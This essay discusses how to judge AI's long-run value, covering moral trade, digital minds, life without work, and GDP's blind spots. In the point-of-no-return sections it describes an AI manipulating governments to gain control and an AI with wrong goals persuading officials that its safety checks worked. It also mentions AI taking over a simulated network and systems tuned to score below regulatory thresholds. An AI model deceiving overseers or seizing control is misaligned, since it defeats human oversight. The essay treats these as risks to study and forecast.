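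Forethought estimates that the quality of the future receives between a tenth and a hundredth of the effort that survival does, which makes additional work on quality more valuable. But survival gets more attention partly because people want to live. By the US government's valuation of life, Americans would pay over $1 trillion for a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point in the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. It is much easier to build support for reducing that risk than for deciding what should happen in other galaxies.

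MacAskill's estimate of quality has also changed a lot. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that he once put it below 1%, raised it to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5% to 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, moving from 1% to 10% cuts the ratio between the two problems from 396 to 36. Either figure supports taking quality seriously, but neither is precise enough to determine how to divide money or effort.

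Forethought's model also assumes that nobody today can change humanity's chances of surviving after this century. This leaves out existential security, which may be one of AI's most valuable long-run benefits. If AI could make civilisation safe for millions of years, work on survival would be worth more than the model implies.

MacAskill proposes that people aim for "viatopia" rather than choose a perfect society now. Viatopia is a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions carefully. AI that helped people reason and reach agreements would contribute far more to this than AI that only made goods cheaper.

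### Why abundance matters again

Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, a thousandfold rise in consumption increases the value of a year of life only from 6 to just under 7. But people can want resources for other purposes. Suppose Ana wants as many people as possible to have good lives. A thousand star systems can support a thousand times as many good lives as one, so they are worth a thousand times as much to her. Ben wants his family and friends to be healthy, safe and comfortable. Part of one planet can provide nearly all of that, so more star systems are worth almost nothing to him.

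Ana's values are linear, meaning that the value she sees in resources grows in proportion to their quantity, while Ben's are satiable. Abundance is therefore extremely important to Ana, even though she may live modestly. She cares mainly about how many resources people eventually put to good use. If she accepts Bostrom's argument, she has little reason to want rapid growth in the next decade, especially if it makes extinction more likely.

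#### A deal between Ana and Ben

Because Ana and Ben want different things, both can get nearly everything they want. If they fight for control of all the galaxies and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect half of what they want. If Ben instead takes the Milky Way and Ana takes the other 20 billion or so galaxies, each gets almost all of what they want. Even if Ben had a 99% chance of winning a fight, he would gain a little from this deal, and Ana would gain a great deal. Forethought describes a similar deal between people with ordinary values and total utilitarians.

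In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines the term as an exchange that both sides think makes the world better or helps them meet their obligations. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups competing for power can often expect to gain more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to government policy. Giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion at the 2018 population, several times the world's annual output. If the economy grew to about $6 quadrillion, the same payments would take 5% of it. Reaching that size would require roughly six doublings, which would take about 140 years at 3% annual growth or 23 years at 20%.

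At that level of wealth, whether the powerful are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. If a state could end poverty everywhere with 0.1% of its income, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would change billions of lives, while raising it from 1% to 10% might change little. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They also want it to cover other causes that cost little and that few people oppose, such as animal welfare.

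They give two further arguments for sharing. The first is that people have most reason to agree to it while nobody knows who will control superintelligence, as is also true of agreements to share power. The second is fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk of extinction, so she should receive a share of the benefits.

#### When sharing is harder

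Billionaires' giving is a reasonable test of whether wealth makes people generous. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the income their wealth could earn. This suggests that very rich people won't spend most of their money on others, but it is much more encouraging for epsilon-magnanimity, which might need 6% or less. However, billionaires choose what to support, and they are subject to taxes and laws that a ruler with superintelligence might not face.

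Bargaining also helps less when both sides have linear values. If Carl wants to build as many temples as possible, he and Ana can divide the galaxies equally, but each then gets only half of what they want, the same as they could expect from an even fight. They would avoid the damage of a war but gain little else.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a solution that works in some cases. Suppose a million people each want simulated copies of themselves, don't care about anyone else's copies, and value a world of happy, flourishing people a thousandth as much as their own copies. Acting alone, each would spend everything on copies. If they all agreed to spend their resources on the flourishing world instead, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. This works only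 if people share a second-best goal, and Ana and Carl may not.

Threats could undo many of these gains. If Carl learned that Ana hated suffering, he could threaten to create a lot of it unless she gave him her galaxies. She would be worse off whether she gave them up or refused. Forethought warns that if suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of the value of the future.

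### Minds that run on computers

Most of the lives in Bostrom's larger estimate would be digital. A digital mind is a program that can think and perhaps feel, whether engineers design it from scratch or copy it from a human brain. If it can suffer or enjoy itself, it may have moral status, meaning its interests count for their own sake. Nobody has a reliable test for this, but the answer could change the value of the future more than any amount of economic growth, because software could support about 10^15 times as many lives as biology in Bostrom's calculation.

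In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider minds that could get far more well-being from the same resources than people do. Such minds might run faster, need less energy, feel more intense pleasure or have no capacity for boredom. Somebody who wanted only to maximise happiness might then give them all resources, leaving none for humans.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a division like the one between Ana and Ben. If digital minds received 99.99% of a vastly larger economy and humans received 0.01%, utilitarians would get nearly everything they want, and humans could still be much richer than they are now. The proposal is attractive as long as humans can keep their 0.01%, but a digital majority that became far more powerful might later take it.

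Digital minds could also be victims on an enormous scale. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a suffering program has no face or voice to arouse sympathy, and that developers already create and discard huge numbers of simple agents during training. If some of those agents could feel, developers might cause great suffering without meaning to. Competition could make this worse, because a country that protected digital workers might lose business to one that let companies exploit them.

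Giving digital minds the same rights as people would create other problems. A mind that doubled its numbers every day would have more than a billion copies after 30 days. If each had a vote, the copies could outvote any country on Earth. Bostrom and colleagues see three options, all unattractive: denying some persons an equal vote, limiting who can create new persons, or letting political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. One version of the first option would make all copies share the original's single vote.

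Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore see dangers on both sides. If people treat conscious programs as property, they could repeat something like slavery with far more victims. If digital voters came to control society, almost everything worthwhile could be lost, at least on the view that distinctively human values are especially important.

### Purpose when nobody needs human effort

A future can also lose much of its value if people have plenty of everything and nothing worth doing. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem, and he distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people can still fill their days with hobbies, exercise and raising children. In "deep redundancy", these activities lose their practical purpose too. A pill could keep people as fit as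 exercise does, a brain implant could teach them a language overnight, and a robot might raise their children better than they would.

Bostrom offers five things that could still make such a life good:

- pleasure, which technology could make far greater than it is today;
- the quality of experience, such as taking pleasure in beauty or truth;
- activities that people value for themselves, such as playing music;
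- artificial purposes, such as the goals of a game;
- ties to other people and to traditions, which can give somebody a reason to act in person.

A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that carried it there would not help. The last item on the list can give people purposes they do not have to invent. If a woman wants her brother to give the speech at her wedding, no machine can do it for him, however well it speaks.

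Bostrom also considers technology that would let people adjust their moods and desires directly, so that they never feel bored. This would solve the problem for anyone who thinks a good life is one that feels good. Someone who thinks a good life needs real achievement could object that a person engineered to be fascinated by counting blades of grass still lacks achievement and has only stopped noticing.

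John Maynard Keynes was less cheerful about life without work. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and that three hours of work a day might be enough. He thought people would dread the leisure because they had spent their lives learning to strive. Output per person in Britain and the United States has grown about as much as he expected, yet full-time workers there still work more than twice the hours he suggested. One possible reason, which Keynes recognised, is that the desire to be superior to other people may have no limit.

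Studies of unemployment support some of his worry. When the main factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that villagers read less despite having far more free time. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging. The villagers were also poor, so this does not separate the effect of losing work from the effect of losing income. In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (1998), Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann followed German workers over several years and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction much more than the lost income could explain.

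But unemployed people usually live among people who have jobs, and part of what hurts may be shame. *Changing Identity* (Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, 2014) tested this and found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although their days changed little. If nobody were expected to work, losing a job might hurt much less.

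An experiment in Bangladesh gives a reason to doubt that shame explains everything. It took place in Rohingya refugee camps, where formal jobs were scarce and being without one was common. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) offered some of the 745 participants paid work, gave others a similar amount of cash, and compared both with a third group. Work improved mental well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

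Refugees in a crowded camp have few of the hobbies, schools and clubs that a rich society could offer, so the experiment may reflect the effects of having nothing to do more than the effects of having no job. It still counts against the idea that a basic income alone would be enough. Bostrom's games and traditions might replace what the refugees gained from work, but before most jobs disappeared, people would need to build the institutions that make such activities matter to others.

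## Whether economic measures misjudge the stakes

The Rohingya refugees who did paid work felt better than those who received cash, but income figures alone could not show this because both groups had about the same income. Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, has the same weakness on a larger scale. It is the figure people most often use to judge how much a technology has changed the world. Economists measure growth with real GDP, which removes the effect of changing prices.

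### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts a medicine only at its price, and longer life can even lower GDP per person. Suppose there are 100 workers who each produce $60,000 a year and 20 retired people, so output is $50,000 per person. If people then live longer and their retirements last 50% longer, there will be 30 retired people, and output per person will fall to about $46,000.

Economic measures also largely leave out free services. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying subscribers in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users. About 96% of users therefore paid nothing, and figures for household spending don't show what they gained. GDP leaves out unpaid work at home too. If a family hired a robot nanny to replace a grandmother who looked after the children for free, GDP would rise even if the children were no better off.

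GDP counts weapons at the price the government pays for them. When North and South each spent $20 billion a year on AI for their armies, neither became safer, but GDP would include that spending just as it would include $20 billion of hospital care. GDP also might not change if a ruler abolished elections while the factories kept running.

Philip Trammell, the economist who questioned Jones's ceiling on well-being, thinks economists could correct many of these omissions. They could ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service, or how much they would pay for better health, and add the answers to GDP. This method would be much harder to apply to the distribution of power. Few people could say what they would pay to prevent a dictatorship that might last for centuries, and most of its victims would be people not yet born, whom economists cannot ask.

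### Why a good loses weight as it gets cheaper

Even goods that GDP includes can come to count for little in the growth figures, because statisticians calculate real growth by averaging the growth of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each.

Suppose people spend $50 on software and $50 on nursing care. Every year, AI doubles the amount of software they get and cuts its price by 90%. The amount of nursing care grows by 1% a year, and people keep spending $50 on it. This table weights software and nursing care by their shares of spending at the start of each year.

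| Year | Spending on software | Software's share of spending | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 2 | $10 | 17% | 17.5% |
| 3 | $2 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 4 | $0.40 | 0.8% | 1.8% |

After four years, people have 16 times as much software, but measured growth has fallen to less than 2% a year because they spend almost nothing on it.

Statisticians have a good reason to change the price weights in GDP. Jess Riedel, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, explains it in a comment on Trammell's *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make almost a sextillion (10^21) of them a year. At 1949 prices, these would be worth roughly ten billion times the world's actual output. The low modern price correctly reflects how little one more transistor is worth, but not how much people would lose if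 all transistors disappeared.

*Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American production of AI, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI computing was still only about $250 billion a year, because the price of a given level of ability fell almost as fast as the quantity rose.

The exact rate is uncertain. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026), which summarizes the research, says that computing capacity more than tripled each year while the computing needed for a given result fell by about two thirds. Together, those figures imply that production grew about ninefold each year, rather than more than 20-fold. The summary also cautions that AI that is 20 times as powerful may not give users 20 times the value, since extra speed and power may be worth less beyond a certain point.

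#### How a new good can lower growth

In Trammell's own example, everyone becomes better off while growth slows down. An economy makes only one good, and output grows by 2% a year. Then machines take over all production and make a new good possible. For 14 years productivity grows by 30% a year, and people use all the extra capacity to make the new good, until they have 66 units of it for each unit of the old one. The two goods have the same price, so the old one accounts for 1/67 of spending.

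After that, output of the old good doubles every year but output of the new one stops growing. GDP growth is then 100% divided by 67, or about 1.5% a year. If nobody had invented the new good, GDP would be growing by 100% a year, but everyone would be worse off.

Trammell concludes that GDP is a good guide for comparing countries but often a poor one for comparing possible futures. Someone who had to live in a random country should nearly always hope for one with a high GDP. But given two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one with slower growth. He expects machines to be able to do everything eventually, yet gives even odds that growth will never exceed ten times its present rate. He also thinks growth could become millions of times faster.

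Riedel is less worried because the odd result comes from how people's wants change as they get richer, which also happened during earlier rises in productivity. GDP and well-being have mostly risen together, and he sees little reason for AI to separate them. That is a fair reply to the claim that GDP will become useless, but it depends on future inventions resembling past ones.

### Growth and the point of no return

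Even a perfect measure of prosperity could give poor warning of danger. In 2020, Kokotajlo argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. He thinks this point could come years before world economic growth speeds up.

Faster economic growth and a point of no return would both result from AI gaining certain abilities, but perhaps different ones. Growth could come from AI doing most jobs cheaply, and a point of no return from AI becoming skilled at persuasion or hacking. Each effect would also have its own delay. Suppose AI becomes able to do most jobs in 2030 and the economy takes eight years to respond, so growth speeds up in 2038. If AI learns to manipulate governments in 2033 and needs two years to gain control, the point of no return comes in 2035, three years before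 the growth. If it learns to manipulate them only in 2040, the growth comes first.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why control might change hands quickly:

- Cost. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace shop workers, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice.
- Building time. Faster growth needs new factories and robots, and new firms have to compete with established ones. A war or a political campaign can be over sooner.
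- Secrecy. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it hardly affects the economy.
- Weak opposition. An AI with the wrong goals might only need to convince officials that its safety checks had worked, which some respected people would already be telling them.

He wrote the last of these when the opposition was, in his words, "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos". By 2026 the head of Anthropic was publicly asking AI companies to slow down, so an AI would now have more people to convince.

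Kokotajlo says the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, at the same time, or years later. He argues that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to explain why both would require the same AI abilities and follow them after the same delay. This is a strong argument against relying on growth as a warning, but it is much less useful for predicting when the danger will arrive.

#### European conquest

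His historical example is European expansion. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output was still roughly following its ancient trend. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. People living under colonial rule in 1700 could not have seen the danger they faced by looking at world GDP.

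Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to stop Western domination. That date is probably too early for much of the world. Britain conquered most of India after 1757, and European states took most of Africa's interior after 1880, when industrial weapons and transport gave them a much larger advantage. The example shows that a big shift in power can come before growth, but some of the largest conquests came during or after it.

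He also warns against relying on the comparison, because it has no clear equivalent of an AI that turns against its makers and other episodes might fit better. He suggests that the internet could correspond to sailing ships and AI to steam engines. In that case, the big technology companies have already done the conquering, and the growth comes next.

### The case for watching the economy

Economic growth is at least easy to measure. According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow "takeoff", or transition to very advanced AI, as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. The economy would have to grow by about 19% a year for four years before it grew by 100% in one. Forecasters who disagree can use this definition to settle a bet.

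Kokotajlo replies that this definition can mislead. In his example, a government builds an AI as capable as a person, but an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The AI is persuasive enough to neutralise its opponents almost at once, yet too expensive to change the economy much for years. The transition is slow by Christiano's definition, even though people lost control quickly.

Kokotajlo would instead judge the speed by factors such as whether small failures give warning of large ones, whether many projects have similar abilities, and how worried people are. These matter more to safety than a growth rate does, but nobody has defined them precisely enough to settle a bet. He accepts that the market value of AI companies might be a better sign than world GDP, because investors can react before the factories are built.

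Another option is to watch GDP in the country that leads in AI. If that country produced a quarter of the world's output and its growth rose from 2% to 10%, world growth would rise by only two percentage points, which a recession elsewhere could hide. The change would be much clearer in the national figure, but that figure would still not reflect an AI that was expensive, secret or mainly useful for politics.

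A more basic argument is that economic output pays for the other benefits. A country that spends 2% of its income on defence can buy ten times as much if it becomes ten times richer. Hospitals, courts and research laboratories also need money. Epoch AI's case for broad automation relies partly on this argument, and the long association between national income and health supports it.

Money is a means to ends such as security and health, and how well it works varies. Nuclear weapons protect North Korea despite its tiny economy, and a nearly free AI doctor could improve health without much economic growth. Economic output is a good proxy for military strength or medical care when they require many workers and machines, but a worse one when a few copies of a program can do the work.

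#### Who owns the machines

Wealth could matter more once AI replaces human labour. Today, rich people often struggle to turn money into results because they have to find and attract talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before Elon Musk's SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. If AI could do the engineering, an investor could buy as many copies of the best engineer as available computers could run.

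People without capital would also lose bargaining power, because strikes would do little harm. Governments would have less reason to educate people and keep them healthy, which they now do partly because a productive population makes a country rich and strong.

In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, the economist Anton Korinek explains AI's economic effects in terms of scarcity. Before the industrial revolution, land limited production, so land was valuable and labour was cheap. Machines then made labour the scarce factor, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI makes labour easy to reproduce, the owners of land, raw materials and perhaps energy could gain most.

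Workers might still earn more in this future. If output rose tenfold while labour's share of income fell from 53% to 10%, total pay would rise by nearly 90%. But owners would receive the other 90% of a much larger income, and their political influence could grow with it.

The argument about capital has two weak points. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes work by Chatterji, Rock and Talamás suggesting that large companies could lose an advantage if any start-up can rent genius-level AI. Wealth also depends on somebody enforcing property rights. A ruler with a loyal AI army could take the data centres, so control of the army may matter more than ownership of shares. Either way, total GDP is the wrong measure, because it would be the same whoever owned the machines.

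### Abilities and economic results in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures let us compare AI's capabilities with its economic effects. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a top score of 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That 17-point difference is slightly more than Epoch AI's usual trend of about 14 points a year. It can't be read as an 11% improvement, because the scale has no natural unit.

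Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion* (2026) suggest that OpenAI's annualised revenue also roughly doubled in less than a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that more large firms were expanding their use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits did not change.

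The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualised figure for a single quarter, and such figures fluctuate. Over the full year, output per hour rose by 2.1%, a figure also given in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Indicator | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
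| OpenAI's annualised revenue | over $20 billion (2025) | over $40 billion (August 2026) |
| Large firms expanding use of AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Firms reporting any effect on profits | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
| Yearly growth in US output per hour | 2.2% (average since late 2019) | 2.1% (year to autumn 2026) |

National productivity growth has averaged 2.2% since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. But the faster period includes years before most firms used AI, and growth in the latest year was no higher than the 2.2% average. AI's abilities have improved a great deal, with no clear sign of this in national productivity.

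#### Missing benefits or slow adoption

Economic statistics may miss some of the gains from AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), based on a representative survey of Korean workers, partly supports this. AI reduced the time people spent on work, but the workers who saved more time did not produce noticeably more. They may have used some of that time for leisure or more satisfying tasks, benefits that GDP does not include.

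Slow adoption is the other main explanation. A firm may have to retrain its staff, change how it works and pay for mistakes before a new technology makes it more productive. Coyle and Poquiz make a related point about steam engines. Economists at the time who tracked what each industry bought from the others would have seen more engines and more cotton, but not the factory system that connected them. To see that system, they would have had to count factories and the people moving to towns.

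Flat company profits suggest that firms are adopting AI slowly. If AI were cutting a company's costs, the savings should appear in its accounts, however government statisticians treat free services or quality. This evidence is not conclusive, because competition might force companies to pass the savings on to customers, and workers might keep the time they save. Still, flat profits make it hard to argue that firms have already made huge gains that are missing only from GDP.

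AI may also be less useful at work than its test scores suggest. Models can answer harder questions every year and still need somebody to check everything they do.

Later data could help distinguish these explanations. If adoption is slow, firms that adopted AI early should report higher profits and output before other firms do. If GDP doesn't capture the benefits, productivity should stay flat while people demand more and more money to give up AI. If the tests exaggerate AI's usefulness, neither pattern should appear.

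Weak productivity growth is not evidence that AI is safe. In 2026, AI models became able to take over a simulated company network while American productivity grew at an ordinary pace. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a dangerous ability can arrive before an economic effect, although breaking into an undefended test network falls far short of a point of no return.

### Wider measures

Government statisticians can already use a "satellite account" to look more closely at one part of the economy. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that such an account gathers activity that ordinary categories scatter across many industries. Korinek and McKelvey want satellite accounts for AI. Korinek discloses in the underlying paper (Korinek, 2026) that he also works at the Anthropic Institute, but the case for better data doesn't depend on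 any company's forecasts.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how heavily each sector and region uses AI, based on surveys and on usage records from AI providers. It also suggests accounts that include how households use their time. These measures would show adoption sooner than GDP does, but not whether users were better off.

*GAGI* (2026) accounts for distribution by multiplying GDP per person by one minus the Gini coefficient, then adjusting for consumer prices. The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. Suppose GDP per person rises by 50% while the Gini coefficient rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and prices stay the same. The index changes by a factor of 1.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so it shows no progress.

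An inequality-adjusted version of GDP is better than GDP alone if most people are falling behind. But the formula depends on a judgment about how much inequality should count, and it leaves out health, freedom and control of the AI. Trammell adds that any index built on real GDP behaves strangely when new goods appear, because real GDP does. This includes indexes that add lifespan or education.

Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* goes furthest, defining value as what something adds to the lasting ability of people and communities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. The definition takes account of who benefits and of environmental limits. Ruan still treats GDP, prices and profits as partial evidence of value.

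The theory also sets minimum levels that other gains cannot offset, so a policy that left people without any say in how they lived could fail no matter how much it raised incomes. Ruan also worries about AI that creates the wants it satisfies. If a companion app made its users lonelier and they then paid more to use it, GDP would rise, but Ruan would not count that as progress.

These are good reasons to look beyond output, and Ruan's list of what matters covers most of the benefits that GDP misses. The theory is much weaker as a guide to decisions. Ruan deliberately leaves the formulas and calibration for later, so people still have to choose the minimum levels and decide how to compare health with freedom. Two committees could make these choices in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same AI system.

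Probably no single number can measure everything that matters. Trammell suggests using energy use to measure how fast people are consuming the universe's resources, and an improved version of the method he developed with Jones to measure well-being. Warning of danger would require testing what AI can do, and tracking power would require recording who controls the largest systems.

### Three decisions that depend on the measure

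#### How fast to build AI

Suppose one policy leads to 10% growth and a 10% risk of extinction, and a more cautious one leads to 8% growth and a 5% risk. Someone who compared only growth rates would choose the first policy, and as long as no disaster happened, each year's GDP figures would seem to support that choice. Someone who also counted the years of life at risk might choose the cautious one.

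Governments could agree on rules before they know how quickly AI will advance. Trammell suggests regulation that takes effect only when AI passes a set threshold, as a compromise between people who fear waiting and people who fear acting too soon. If the threshold were based on GDP growth, the regulation might take effect after the point of no return, or never. A threshold based on cyber abilities or on how much AI research is automated would take effect sooner, though developers might train their systems to score below it.

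#### Who gets access

A company that used revenue to decide who got access to its best AI system would sell it to whoever paid most. An investment bank might pay far more than a rural clinic, even if the clinic could save hundreds of lives with the system. A company that prioritised security might withhold the system from both until developers had limited its ability to attack computers. A company concerned about the balance of power would favour courts and opposition parties, whose payments might add very little to GDP.

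Measured output can even rise when people lose access to a service. Suppose an AI company closes a free service with 100 million users, and five million of them start paying $200 a year. GDP rises by up to $1 billion, depending on what those people would otherwise have bought, while 95 million people lose the service.

#### What to share

Judged by total output, a fast-growing economy can look successful even when most people's wages stand still. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the part of growth that exceeds the growth in workers' income. Some of this gap is already visible in the United States, where labour received 53.0% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0%, about half as fast as output per hour. The decline in labour's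 share may have other causes besides AI.

Korinek and McKelvey fear that a finance ministry relying on ordinary statistics would not prepare for a collapse in wage tax revenue. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* quotes their warning that "a windfall that cannot be seen cannot be shared". Trammell suggests a basic income that would start to grow only if capital's share of income passed 80%. People who doubt that wages will fall could accept this policy, since it would cost nothing if they were right.

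Cash would be enough if the main problem were low income. But a monthly payment offers little protection from a ruler who can stop it, so if the main problem were who has control, people might also need shares in AI companies, votes on how governments use AI, or their own access to good systems.

Sharing the gains from AI between countries is harder still. Agrawal and colleagues describe work by Athey and Morton in which people in countries that import AI lose their jobs to machines and also pay high prices to a foreign monopoly. World GDP could rise while those countries became poorer. A government can tax winners to compensate losers within its own country, but Korinek points out that no effective system exists for doing this across borders.
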